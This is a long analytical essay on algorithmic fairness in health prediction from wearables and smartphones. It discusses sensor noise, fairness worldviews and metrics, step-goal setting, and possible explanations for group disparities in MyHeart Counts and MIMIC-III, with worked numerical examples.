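Illness can make a signal easier to read. Yfantidou and colleagues describe a radio-based sleep monitor that worked better for people with severe sleep apnoea than for people with milder cases. In severe apnoea, frequent pauses in breathing disturb the signal in informative ways.

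### What noise in an input does to predictions

A watch that undercounts steps shifts a group's data in one direction. Random errors, which are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, have a different effect. Suppose an app uses a watch reading to estimate how many steps a person really takes on a typical day. The true values average 8,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and each reading equals the true value plus random noise. The best straight-line prediction is:

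prediction = 8,000 + b × (reading − 8,000)

b = variance of the true values ÷ (variance of the true values + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000, b is 0.8, and a reading of 12,000 gives a prediction of 11,200. If the standard deviation is 2,000, b is 0.5, and the same reading gives 10,000. Very high readings tend to be ones where the noise was positive, so the model is more accurate if it moves its predictions towards the average, and it should move them further when the sensor is noisier.

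Now suppose groups A and B have the same true activity, but the noise is 1,000 steps for A and 2,000 for B. The table gives the typical error in steps (the root mean squared error).

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each group | 894 | 1,414 | 1.20 million |
| Shared model, groups of equal size | 985 | 1,451 | 1.14 million |
| Shared model, B is 10% of users | 900 | 1,587 | 1.71 million |

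The groups have equal base rates whatever threshold defines an active person, yet predictions for B are worse in every row. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a difference in noise. A better sensor or longer measurement could reduce it, but data from more users could not.

The last row shows how poor sampling can add to the effect of a poor sensor. When B is small, the shared model gives readings about as much weight as suits A, which is too much for B. The ADD, the ratio of the shared model's gap to the separate models' gap, is then 1.42, compared with 0.95 when the groups are the same size. Unequal noise can therefore amplify error gaps, but only when the group with the worse sensor is also scarce in the training data.

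Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that even equal noise can affect groups unequally. If group A averages 8,000 steps and group B 7,000, a shared model with a slope b of 0.8 gives them average predictions only 800 steps apart. It pulls predictions towards the overall average, underestimating A and overestimating B. Noise of this kind narrows the gap between average predictions, which is the opposite of amplification.

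Giving the model the group label corrects both averages, but it also means that people with the same true step count get different predictions because of their group. With the same b of 0.8 within each group, two people who both truly take 9,000 steps would get predictions 200 steps apart on average. Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets. The difference in error between groups grew in the two datasets where the groups differed in their averages and spread, and stayed about the same in the third, where the groups were similar.

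### When the same behaviour means different things

Even a perfect sensor would not help if the behaviour it measures meant something different in each group. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, tested this with smartphone data and depression. The 650 participants, from across the United States, contributed six samples each, or 3,900 in total. Each sample combined two weeks of data on location, phone use and sleep with answers to a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression. The researchers had deliberately recruited many people with symptoms, and 46% of samples were above the questionnaire's usual threshold for clinically significant depression.

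The best model had an AUC of 0.55, meaning it ranked a random sample with depression above a random one without it only 55% of the time. Adler and colleagues had expected a low AUC because similar models had done well in small, uniform groups and badly in large, mixed ones. They wanted to know why the results differed.

To find out, they calculated three versions of the AUC for each group:

- The subgroup AUC compares depressed and healthy members of the same group.
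- The second measure compares depressed members of the group with healthy people outside it. A low value means that the model underestimates the group's risk.
- The third compares healthy members of the group with depressed people outside it. A low value means that the model overestimates the group's risk.

The second and third are necessary because a model can rank people perfectly within each group and still fail overall. In the researchers' illustration, a model gives every younger person a higher score than every older person. Its subgroup AUC is 1 for both groups, but its overall AUC is only 0.75 because it ranks healthy younger people above depressed older people.

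Women made up 74% of the sample, but the model's errors disadvantaged both sexes. It tended to score men too low and women too high, so in practice men would face more missed cases and women more false alarms. It gave a depressed man a higher score than a healthy woman only 52% of the time. The subgroup AUC for men was also 0.52, lower than for women.

The differences were larger for income and employment. Among people from families earning less than $20,000 a year, the subgroup AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model scored healthy unemployed people lower than depressed people from other employment groups only 38% of the time, so it usually ranked them in the wrong order. Depressed employed people, by contrast, tended to score too low.

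Adler and colleagues looked for behaviours whose link to depression changed direction between groups. More phone use in the morning was associated with less depression among people aged 18 to 25 (standardised coefficient −0.77) but more among those aged 65 to 74 (+0.60). A regular daily pattern of movement was associated with less depression among employed people (−0.16) but more among people classed as on disability (+0.44). They suggest that travel may be more stressful for people who have to visit government offices to receive payments, or who had to go out to work during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the study took place.

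A shared model fits poorly when a behaviour's weight has opposite signs in different groups. Suppose the weight is −0.2 in a group that makes up 80% of the data and +0.4 in the remaining 20%. If the behaviour varies equally in both groups, a simple shared model will give it a weight of about −0.08, which is too weak for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority.

Subgroup size did not appear to be associated with subgroup AUC. This counts against the idea that the model failed some groups merely because they were small, and suggests that recruiting more people like them would not be enough. But when every AUC is close to 0.5, there is little variation for group size to explain. Differences in depression prevalence were sometimes associated with the other two measures, so prevalence may account for part of the pattern.

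Some of the reversals may also be due to chance. The study examined many behaviours in many groups, and only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74. The intervals around the AUCs come from reshuffling the same 650 people into different training and test sets, so they understate how much the results might change with new participants. The effects of group membership on individual risk scores were small, at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. All participants used Android phones, and the researchers dropped 288 people who had not answered the questionnaire in every reporting period.

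Other research supports the finding of poor accuracy more than the explanation that behaviours change meaning between groups. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites research in which predictions of depression from GPS data were much worse in a large, varied sample than among students. *PULSE* (2026) notes that when the GLOBEM project tested 18 algorithms on four datasets, many results were near chance when a model was applied to a new dataset. Neither result shows that the explanation is right, since people in different datasets also differ in their phones and circumstances. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* had too few participants to build separate models by gender.

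Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, came closer to a direct test. Their model used call records to classify people's mental health as high or low, and its accuracy differed by 15.85 percentage points between women and men. They then adjusted each input according to how a person ranked within their own gender, so that a number of calls that was unusually high for a woman counted the same as one that was unusually high for a man. The gap fell to 1.66 points, as one would expect if the same number of calls meant different things for women and men. But the study had only 21 women, so the original gap is equivalent to the model classifying about three women differently.

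### Can earlier faults explain a wider gap in the predictions?

One objection to this view is that faults in the data should already be present in the labels, so they don't explain why a model's predictions would differ between groups by more than the labels do. This is correct for faults in sampling and labels, which can make a measured difference misleading but can't widen it.

Noise in the inputs is different because it can make predictions unequal between groups even when the labels are equal and accurate. In the regression example, 15.9% of people in each group truly take more than 10,000 steps a day. Suppose the app calls someone highly active if it predicts that they take more than 10,000.

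| | Group A selected | Group B selected | DIR (B divided by A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| A separate model for each group | 13.2% | 7.9% | 0.60 |
| Shared model, groups of equal size | 7.3% | 12.5% | 1.71 |
| Shared model, B is 10% of users | 11.8% | 17.4% | 1.48 |

The separate model for group B pulls its noisy readings so far towards 8,000 that few predictions reach 10,000. The shared model pulls both groups' readings equally strongly, so B's predictions stay more spread out and more of them reach 10,000 by chance. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes the second effect in hiring and admissions, where a selector who ignores group membership can choose too few people from the group with the less variable estimates. If the cut-off were below the average, both effects would reverse.

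A worse sensor can contribute to a gap that the labels do not contain, but only if the app applies a cut-off to the predicted number of steps. The direction of the gap depends on how the model treats the two groups. If the app displayed the predicted number instead, both groups would have the same average in every row of the table.

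## The view that models should reflect real differences between groups

Some gaps in recorded activity reflect real differences between groups. If people with severe joint disease walk less, a model that predicts fewer high-activity days for them is correct, and forcing it to predict the same number for every group would make it less accurate. But people usually can't tell from a dataset alone whether a gap is real, so anyone who calls a model's predictions fair or unfair is making an assumption about whether it is.

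### Two assumptions about what the data show

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separated three things that researchers often treat as one. The construct is the quality a decision should depend on, such as how much a person can walk. The observation is what someone measured, such as recorded steps. The decision might be a step goal. An algorithm receives only the observation, so its designers must assume something about how the observation relates to the construct.

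"What you see is what you get" is the belief that the distance between any two people in the data differs from the true distance between them by at most a small amount. "We're all equal" is the belief that the construct has essentially the same distribution in every group. Under this belief, individuals can still differ, but a difference between groups in the data must come from distortion.

Friedler and colleagues called a decision process fair if it treats similar people similarly. They showed that designers can guarantee this only if they assume that the data accurately reflect the people measured, an assumption called "what you see is what you get". Suppose two people each walk 8,000 steps, but one uses a rolling walker and her watch misses 36% of her steps, so the records show 8,000 and about 5,100. An algorithm with only these records can't distinguish this pair from two people who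 really walked different amounts. To guarantee that groups receive similar decisions on the whole, designers need to assume that the groups are alike overall in the traits relevant to the decision, an assumption called "we're all equal".

Researchers often adopt one of these beliefs through their choice of measure. Yfantidou and colleagues note that their use of the DIR in MyHeart Counts assumes that all groups are equally able to be active. They also describe algorithmic bias as objective, unlike fairness. The ratio itself is objective, but treating 1 as its ideal value depends on that assumption. In their later study of self-supervised training, they used the DIR alongside ratios of error rates, which they regard as a middle ground between the two beliefs.

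Training on recorded labels without correcting them amounts to assuming that the labels are accurate. Much of the case for a single cut-off rests on the same assumption. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) defends a single cut-off because it holds everyone to the same standard, even though error rates will then generally differ between groups. That defence works only if the estimated risks are accurate for everyone.

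People's judgements of fairness seem to depend on what they think caused a gap in accuracy. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary cancer-prediction system. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three shared models, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed, participants tended to rate a shared model that kept the difference as fairer.

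This is slightly odd, because 88% for both would have helped one group without hurting the other. Perhaps participants doubted it was achievable. The paper is also inconsistent about whether unequal amounts of training data made a gap more acceptable (according to the abstract) or less (according to the introduction). Many participants probably had technical training, since Tong and colleagues recruited partly through a computer science department and data science groups.

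### Which measure follows from which assumption

Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, worked out which fairness measure each assumption supports. They write Y′ for the construct, Y for the recorded label, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the group. For a yes-or-no prediction, a model has disparity amplification if:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | Z = 1)|

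Disparity amplification means that the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the gap between their true rates, which may differ from the rates in the labels. In the earlier example, two groups are equally active, but a watch misses 10% of one group's steps. A model that merely copied the labels would have disparity amplification, because it would select the groups at different rates when the true gap is zero.

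Yeom and Tschantz say that an assumption supports a measure if two things hold. Every model that satisfies the measure must be free of disparity amplification, and every perfect model must satisfy it. They proved that:

- If we're all equal, the measure is demographic parity, which means equal selection rates. A model with no gap in its predictions can't exceed the true gap, and a perfect model would have no gap either.
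- If what you see is what you get, the measure is equalized odds. By the earlier formula for selection rates, equal error rates can't widen the true gap, and a perfect model passes too.

Suppose 60% of users without diabetes and 30% of users with diabetes are truly active. A model with false negative and false positive rates of 20% in both groups would label 56% and 38% of them as active, respectively, reducing the gap from 30 percentage points to 18.

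Either assumption causes problems if it is wrong. If true rates differ, demographic parity limits a model's average accuracy across the two groups to 1 minus half the true gap, which is 85% in this example. Equalized odds does not protect against distorted labels, because a model can reproduce the distortion without any measured errors.

Predictive parity, which requires a yes or a no to be as reliable in one group as in the other, does even less to limit disparity. If the labels are true, it forces the gap in predictions to be at least as large as the real gap. A developer therefore can't rule out amplification by showing that the app's predictions are equally reliable in both groups.

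Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often exactly true. They propose a compromise that assumes a fraction α of the recorded gap is real and limits the gap in predictions to α times the recorded gap. If recorded rates were 60% and 30% and half the difference was real, the model's predicted rates could differ by up to 15 percentage points. They suggest setting α through social research and public dialogue.

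### Whether a lower goal is a harm

Joint disease is the best example of why models should trust the data. Severe knee arthritis can make long walks painful, however carefully anyone collects the data. If an app gave everyone a goal of 10,000 steps, some people couldn't reach it, or could reach it only in pain. For people who take insulin for diabetes, a sudden increase in exercise can also cause dangerously low blood sugar.

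Unreachable goals may also discourage people. Yfantidou and colleagues cite research suggesting that a mismatch between users' expectations and their data can increase anxious self-attention and fear of failure, and lead users to stop tracking. People with chronic illnesses may be especially prone to these effects.

Ignoring real differences can also direct medical care to the wrong people. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) discusses diabetes screening, which takes patients' time and money but typically benefits those whose risk is above 1.5%. If a clinic screened equal shares of two groups with different risks, some people would have tests they didn't need or others would miss tests that could help them.

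The case is weaker for the difference between women and men, because it is much harder to identify a physical limit that would explain it. Yfantidou and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's view that women, among other groups, often have less access to safe and affordable places to be active. Caring for relatives may also leave some women less time for exercise. A low goal could then entrench the difference, because a woman who meets it gets no encouragement to do more, her record stays low, and the next model learns from that record.

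The World Health Organization's list also includes people with disabilities and chronic diseases, so a lack of suitable places to exercise may explain some of the gap for users with joint problems.

Part of the recorded difference may come from people leaving their phones on their desks. In MyHeart Counts, 46% of men but only 28% of women had any data from an Apple Watch.

Unrecorded steps make women look less active than they are, whereas unequal access to safe places to walk means that they really do walk less. Much of the disagreement is about what the model should predict. A forecast of tomorrow's steps should correct for the unrecorded steps but include the effects of unequal access. A goal is supposed to change how much a woman walks, so it should depend more on how much she could walk with a safe park nearby. Both unrecorded steps and unequal access distort estimates of that ability.

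Both sides also assume that goals affect how much people walk. If they don't, a low goal won't entrench low activity and a high one is unlikely to injure anyone. Yfantidou and colleagues studied predictions, not what users did after receiving a goal, so their results can't show how large either harm is. Goals that are too high seem the greater concern for people with joint disease, while goals that are too low seem the greater concern for women in general.

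### A step goal for an active woman with diabetes

For example, a woman with diabetes might walk 9,500 steps a day. Her app counts users as active if they average more than 8,000 steps, and it can set a high goal of 10,000 steps or a low goal of 6,000. As before, 60% of users without diabetes and 30% of users with diabetes are active. The table compares three ways of setting goals, with the figure for users without diabetes first in each pair.

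| Basis for the goal | Her goal | Users given the high goal | DIR | Active users given the low goal | Inactive users given the high goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 10,000 | 100%, 100% | 1 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Her group's average | 6,000 | 100%, 0% | 0 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| Her own history | 10,000 | 60%, 30% | 0.5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Equal goals satisfy demographic parity. They also satisfy equalized odds, but only because the app ignores everything about the user. A goal of 6,000 steps for everyone would also pass both tests, but it would be useless to the user.

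The app could keep parity and suit more people by giving the high goal to 60% of each group. Every active user would then get the high goal, but in every 100 users with diabetes, 30 of the 70 inactive users would get it too. Average accuracy would be 85%, the most that parity allows here. All the errors would affect inactive people with diabetes, who may be most at risk from a hard goal.

Goals based on the group's average fail both tests and widen a true gap of 30 points to 100. They could still come from calibrated scores, if the app gave every user without diabetes a probability of 0.6 and every user with diabetes a probability of 0.3. They also suit an average of 65% of people, compared with 45% for a universal goal of 10,000 steps. But this woman gets a goal far below what she already walks because of what other people with diabetes do. Her goal could also change if the developer grouped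 her with women instead.

The personalised model in MyHeart Counts similarly gave active users with diabetes only low goals. Yfantidou and colleagues found no significant performance benefit from personalisation for either majority or minority groups, so it is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy.

Goals based on her own history satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity but not demographic parity. The disparate impact ratio of 0.5 is well outside the four-fifths range, even though it exactly matches the true difference between the groups. This assumes the app makes no errors, but a real app would have to estimate who is active from imperfect records.

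A goal based on her history can also work despite a faulty sensor if the app sets a number instead of choosing between a high goal and a low one. If her phone misses 20% of her steps, it records 7,600 a day, which would put her below the app's threshold. But a goal 5% above her recorded average would be 7,980 recorded steps, or 9,975 real ones, which is still 5% more than she walks now. A universal goal of 10,000 recorded steps would require 12,500 real steps from her.

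A user's step history is less useful for setting her goal if something other than ability limits how much she walks. A woman who walks 4,000 steps a day because her neighbourhood feels unsafe would get a goal of 4,200. The app would need to ask her why she walks so little, because step counts don't show whether the cause is a painful knee or a dangerous road.

### Why enlarging a difference is hard to defend

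Under the "we're all equal" assumption, any gap in selection rates is a fault, and a larger gap is worse. Under "what you see is what you get," the data can justify a gap as large as the recorded one but no larger. In Yeom and Tschantz's compromise, the acceptable gap is between zero and the recorded gap. A critic can therefore object to a model that widens the recorded gap without deciding which assumption is right. By this standard, the hypertension result in MyHeart Counts is harder to excuse than the results for diabetes or joint problems, because the model had little recorded difference to reflect.

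The labels may understate a real difference, perhaps because people with hypertension take their watches off on bad days. Predictions with a wider gap between groups might then be closer to the truth, but a model trained on those labels would be more accurate only by luck. Yeom and Tschantz also accept that it can be fair to amplify a disparity in favour of a group that has suffered historical wrongs. That might justify giving women extra coaching, but not setting them fewer high goals.

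The main exception is that a yes-or-no decision can enlarge a true gap even when it is as accurate as the available information allows. In the earlier example of calibrated scores, the groups had base rates of 50% and 36% but selection rates of 50% and 20%. To match group B's base rate, the app would have to select another 16% of that group's days, each with only a 30% chance of being a high-activity day. Accuracy in group B would drop from 68% to about 62%.

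*Mind the Gap* (2024) explains this effect in general terms. It divides the gap between groups in the best yes-or-no predictions into two parts, the gap in scores and the gap in the "margin complement", which is the amount by which the cut-off changes each score. In the example, the scores account for 14 of the 30 points and the cut-off for the other 16. Under the paper's causal assumptions, group membership influences the scores exactly as much as it influences the true outcome, so any additional influence on the predictions comes from the cut-off. The paper concludes that decisions based on cut-offs need more regulatory oversight.

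The exception is strongest where someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen a person for diabetes. Suppose everyone in one group had a 1.4% risk and everyone in another had a 1.6% risk. With a cut-off of 1.5%, a clinic would screen all of the second group and none of the first, and each person would get the better option for them. However, people this close to the cut-off gain or lose very little either way, so the clinic could screen both groups with little harm to anyone's health.

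The case for the exception is much weaker for step goals, because an app can set a goal at any number. Even if the app offers only two goals, the most accurate choice may not be the least harmful, because a goal that is too easy for an active woman and a goal that is unsafe for someone with a bad knee each count as one error.

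## Which explanation fits the wearable results

None of the four explanations fits every result. In the table, "labels only" means an explanation could account for a difference in the recorded outcomes but not for a larger difference in the predictions.

| Result | Training magnifies base rates | Base rates, noise or small samples make errors unequal | Sampling and sensors | Real differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
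| Diabetes: less recorded activity, only low goals for active users | Fits | Fits | Labels only | Labels only |
| Joint problems: less recorded activity, unequal predictions | Fits | Fits | Labels only | Labels only |
| Women: somewhat less recorded activity, unequal predictions | Fits if the gap widened | Fits if the gap widened | Labels only | Labels only |
| Hypertension: labels near parity, unequal predictions | Poor fit | Fits if noise was unequal or the sample unlucky | Fits only through noisy inputs | Does not fit |
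| LifeSnaps: no significant difference | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| MIMIC-III: similar death rates for women and men, more predicted deaths for women | Poor fit | Possible | Possible | Does not fit |

LifeSnaps had only 71 participants, so its result rules out very little. Missed steps, real difficulty in walking and a cut-off could all have contributed to the result for joint problems, and nobody can separate their effects using the published results. The other rows are more informative.

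### Diabetes and the cut-off

The personalised model gave active users with diabetes only low goals, which is what the cut-off mechanism would produce if step histories were a poor guide to the next day. In the earlier example of calibrated scores, 36% of group B's days were high-activity days. If the step history added no information, the model would give every group B day a score of 0.36, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it would select none of them. This explanation is an inference, because Yfantidou and colleagues did not publish their scores in a form that would confirm it.

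A step history surely helps prediction, since people who walked a lot yesterday are more likely to walk a lot tomorrow. But the mechanism also works with a weak signal. In the formula from Leino and colleagues, the most accurate classifier misses a share 1 − Φ(β + D/2) of high-activity days, where D is again the signal strength. The table gives this share for three base rates, along with the AUROC for each D.

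| Signal (D) | AUROC | Base rate 50% | Base rate 36% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 45% missed | 99% missed | 100% missed |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 40% missed | 82% missed | 99% missed |
| 1 | 0.76 | 31% missed | 53% missed | 81% missed |

With a base rate of 20%, even a moderately useful history would leave almost every active day below the cut-off. Whether the base rate for diabetes was that low depends on the unpublished definition of a high-activity day.

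In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released more recent data from the same app, My Heart Counts, covering 11,894 people, and tested methods for filling in artificially hidden parts of a day. For the activity measurements, the safe guess of always inserting the most common value cut the error by about 46% compared with carrying the last reading forward. The best neural network for single days cut it by 40%. Some of these measurements are mostly zero, so a method that never predicts any movement there is usually right.

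The low goals could also partly reflect a small sample. Suppose the test set contained five active users with diabetes, each user's days were all alike, and the model missed 82% of such users. The model would miss all five about 36% of the time. In that case, a slightly larger test set might have included someone with diabetes who received a high goal.

### Why personalised models had larger gaps

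The cut-off mechanism also explains why personalisation could make the DIR worse. A separate model for group B can learn that only 36% of the group's days are high-activity days. A shared model with no information about group membership starts from the overall rate, which is about 49% if group B contributes a tenth of the days and group A's rate is 50%.

The next table compares the two, assuming that high-activity days look the same in both groups' inputs and that low-activity days do too. The DIR of the labels is 0.72 throughout.

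| Signal (D) | DIR, shared model | DIR, separate models | Accuracy gained in group B by separating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.8 points |

The shared model narrows the gap and the separate models widen it, although each is as accurate as its information allows. In MyHeart Counts, personalised models also had DIRs further from parity than the shared model in almost every case, which is probably the best evidence that the cut-off mechanism operated there.

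The shared model's results fit less well. It moved some groups away from parity, whereas the shared model in the table always moves the group towards it. This is probably because real step histories differ between groups. The two days before an active day may be quieter for someone with diabetes than for someone else, so even a model that isn't given diabetes status would give that active day a lower score.

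The shared model might have recognised diabetes and behaved like a separate model. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (Wu, Zhu and Xu, 2026) describes StepFM, a model trained on step counts alone and used to identify people's health conditions. With a week of data from an American health survey, its AUROC was 0.85 for diabetes, 0.75 for high blood pressure and 0.73 for arthritis. Its average over 21 conditions was 0.69 with one day of data and 0.72 with three. StepFM used minute-by-minute counts, so a model using the 48 hourly counts in MyHeart Counts would probably identify conditions somewhat less accurately.

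An AUROC of 0.85 would fall far short of identifying who has diabetes. If one user in ten has the condition and the step patterns follow bell curves, a pattern typical of diabetes raises the probability that a user has it from 10% to about 25%. That would move the model's score from 0.49 to 0.47, whereas certainty would move it to 0.36. In one of the image experiments by Hall and colleagues, the group signal was much clearer but still fell short of certainty, and when the group determined the class completely, the predictions slightly understated the difference. Recognising diabetes from steps could have added to the shared model's gap, but it probably did not create most of it.

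Yfantidou and colleagues found no significant performance benefit from personalisation, which is awkward for the cut-off explanation because the separate models in the table are more accurate for group B. A gain of one or two points might have been too small for their study to detect. Alternatively, personalisation may have given too much weight to weak inputs, as gradient descent tends to do when data are scarce. Leino and colleagues studied this fault in neural networks by treating the last layer as a simple linear classifier and everything before it as fixed. Personalisation in MyHeart Counts retrained that last layer alone, using only one group's data. Overweighting could have cancelled any gain in accuracy while still moving the DIR away from parity.

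Adding users to a small group would help separate these two causes. An excess caused by overweighting should shrink as the group grows, but one caused by a cut-off on a weak signal should remain.

### Separate models as a baseline and as a problem

The personalisation result seems to conflict with research on error gaps. The ADD measures amplification against a baseline of separate models, so those models show no amplification by definition. In MyHeart Counts, however, the models closest to that baseline had the worst DIRs.

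The ADD and DIR results do not conflict, because the ADD is based on errors and the DIR is based on selection rates. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 days, with 50 high-activity days in group A and 40 in group B.

| | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: missed, wrongly flagged | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Group B: missed, wrongly flagged | 18, 6 | 15, 15 |
| Error rates, A and B | 20%, 24% | 20%, 30% |
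| Error gap | 4 points | 10 points |
| Selection rates, A and B | 50%, 28% | 50%, 40% |
| DIR (labels: 0.80) | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The shared model has an ADD of 10/4, or 2.5, but it reproduces the difference in the labels exactly. The separate models have a much smaller error gap but widen the difference in prediction rates. A developer who wanted to avoid mistakes about individual users in group B would choose separate models, and one who wanted to keep the group totals accurate would choose the shared model.

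Personalised models are also only partly separate, whereas Subramonian and colleagues use fully separate models as their baseline. They keep all the earlier layers of the shared network, which were trained mostly on data from users without diabetes. If those layers suit people with diabetes badly, retraining only the last layer won't fully correct this. The personalisation result therefore shows what happened to prediction rates after a partial separation, but the ADD for these users remains unknown.

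### Hypertension

Hypertension doesn't fit a simple base-rate account, because the recorded difference was small and left little for training to magnify.

However, "near parity" could still include a modest difference in base rates. Under the four-fifths convention, a group with a base rate of 43% would pass when compared with one at 50%, because the ratio is 0.86. With a signal strength of 1, separate classifiers would select 38% and 50% of days, a ratio of 0.75, which would fail the convention without any new source of bias. But this requires a model with access to hypertension status, and the shared model received only step counts.

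The mix of 48-hour histories must have differed between users with and without hypertension in the test set, because otherwise the shared model would have selected both groups equally often, whatever they did the next day. A large difference in total steps should also have appeared in the labels, because one day's label is part of the next day's history. The remaining possibilities are the timing of the steps, how much they varied, and chance differences between the users in the test set.

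Timing could matter through other conditions that often accompany hypertension. Suppose 30% of users with hypertension and 5% of other users have diabetes, and hypertension itself has no effect on activity. With base rates of 36% for people with diabetes and 50% for everyone else, the DIR of the labels for hypertension would be 0.93. If the model selected half of the days from people without diabetes but none from people with it, the DIR of the predictions would fall to 0.74. If only 20% of users with hypertension had diabetes, the two ratios would be 0.96 and 0.84. Diabetes could create a gap in the predictions for hypertension even if the labels had almost none, but only if many users had both conditions and the model nearly always rejected those with diabetes. Age could have a similar effect. Recalculating the DIR without users with diabetes would be a simple test.

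There is inconsistent evidence that step patterns reveal hypertension itself. Wu and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.75 in two rounds of the American survey but only 0.56 in a British group with hourly step counts. The British participants took a test for geriatric depression, so they were probably older. Perhaps steps predicted hypertension in the American data partly by revealing people's ages, which would help less in a group where most participants were old. That would suggest the models detect traits correlated with high blood pressure rather than a pattern specific to it.

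Unequal sensor noise is a less convincing explanation. In the earlier regression example, a shared model selected too many people from the group with noisier readings when the cut-off was above average. The study lists users with hypertension among the worst affected, which suggests that the model selected too few of them. Unusually steady routines would produce that result, because fewer of these users' histories would reach the levels that lead to a high-activity prediction. However, there is no published measure of how much their routines varied.

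The choice of cut-off could turn a harmless difference in scores into a large gap. Suppose 42% of days are high-activity days in both groups. The model gives 40% of group A's days a score of 0.6 and the rest 0.3, and it gives 20% of group B's days a score of 0.7 and the rest 0.35. Both groups have an average score of 0.42, and the scores can be perfectly calibrated. The DIR is 0.5 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 2.5 with a cut-off of 0.32. If something like this happened with hypertension, changing the cut-off could remove or reverse the gap.

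Chance is also a serious possibility, because the researchers compared several groups, and each added comparison makes a spurious change in at least one group more likely. With ten independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%. On the current evidence, chance and correlated conditions seem the most plausible explanations for the hypertension result.

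### MIMIC-III

In MIMIC-III, the supervised model narrowed the large gaps between groups and widened the small one between women and men. This is almost the reverse of what the base-rate explanation predicts.

Women had more false alarms than men and slightly fewer missed deaths. Less informative records for women would normally increase both kinds of error. This pattern would instead arise if the model gave women higher scores than men at the same level of risk. That could happen if some measurements that signal danger in men are more common among women who recover.

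A difference in the records can't be the whole explanation, because models trained in different ways on the same records had ratios from 1.16 to 1.92. Something in training must have affected the ratios, unless random variation between runs was very large.

MIMIC-III is a useful second example of predictions differing more than outcomes do. But predicting deaths in intensive care is so unlike predicting activity that the example gives little support to any one explanation of the hypertension result over the others.

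### Did the general models amplify the gap for women?

For women, the published results support only the claim that the general models repeated the gap, because Yfantidou and colleagues do not report the two ratios needed to tell whether the gap widened.

In theory, a shared model could narrow, repeat or widen the gap between men's and women's rates of high-activity days. Suppose 50% of men's days and 45% of women's days are high-activity, a ratio of 0.90, and women contribute about a sixth of the days. If the signal strength is 1 and active and inactive days look the same for both sexes, a shared model would have a DIR of 0.96 and separate models would have a DIR of 0.82. A real shared model could fall anywhere between these values, depending on how much women's step histories differ from men's.

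In the new My Heart Counts release, Schuetz and colleagues trained models to forecast the next 24 hours of steps, heart rate, sleep and other measurements, and compared them with a simple forecast based on earlier readings. The best model overall reduced error by 37.1% for women and 37.3% for men. Another reduced it by 37.8% for women and 33.4% for men. These results are some indirect evidence against the idea that models generally learn much less about women's daily patterns because most participants are men.

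However, each percentage is relative to the simple forecast for the same sex. If that forecast were off by 500 steps for women and 400 for men, a 37% reduction would still leave errors of 315 and 252 steps. The percentages also combine many kinds of measurement and don't show whether a model forecast too little activity for women, so equal improvement doesn't rule out amplification of prediction rates.

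Results for filling in missing data were less even across groups. Of 15 methods other than the baseline, 14 scored lower for women than for men, younger people or older people. The difference was small for the best single-day method, which reduced error by 59.4% for women and 62.1% for men. Women's recordings might be slightly harder to reconstruct, or the models might have learned men's patterns better. Either way, an app that fills gaps before making predictions could introduce a difference between women and men at that stage.

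### Similar architectures and the parity test set

The DIRs in MyHeart Counts were nearly identical across architectures, but training could still be a cause because the networks presumably shared the same training objective and cut-off.

The cut-off mechanism would also produce close agreement. If 48 hours of step data allow only a rough forecast, all good models will produce similar scores, and a cut-off will turn those scores into similar gaps. Other studies suggest that step data do limit forecasts in this way. Wu and colleagues found that the same conditions were easy or hard for very different models. A logistic regression using 99 hand-designed step features had an average AUROC of 0.71, only slightly below StepFM's 0.73. When Schuetz and colleagues predicted medical conditions, none of their more complex models beat a simple linear one overall, although the linear model had the advantage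 of also using each person's age, sex and body mass index.

The agreement is weak evidence against the idea that the networks used group membership as a shortcut. In the image experiments by Hall and colleagues, amplification changed with the depth and width of the network. If a similar shortcut had caused the wearable gaps, networks of different capacities should have disagreed more, but the architectures in MyHeart Counts may have had similar capacities.

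The gap was smaller when Yfantidou and colleagues tested the model on data resampled to parity. They used the same trained model in both tests, so the smaller gap does not show that the data caused the problem and training did not. If resampling gave each group the same base rate and left its error rates unchanged, it removed the part of the gap that came directly from unequal outcomes, and any remaining gap came from unequal error rates.

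Two versions of the earlier example show why the size of the reduction matters. Group A's base rate is 50% and group B's is 36%. The parity test set raises group B's rate to 50%.

| | DIR, ordinary test set | DIR, parity test set |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates 20% in both groups | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Error rates from the calibrated-score example | 0.40 | 0.46 |

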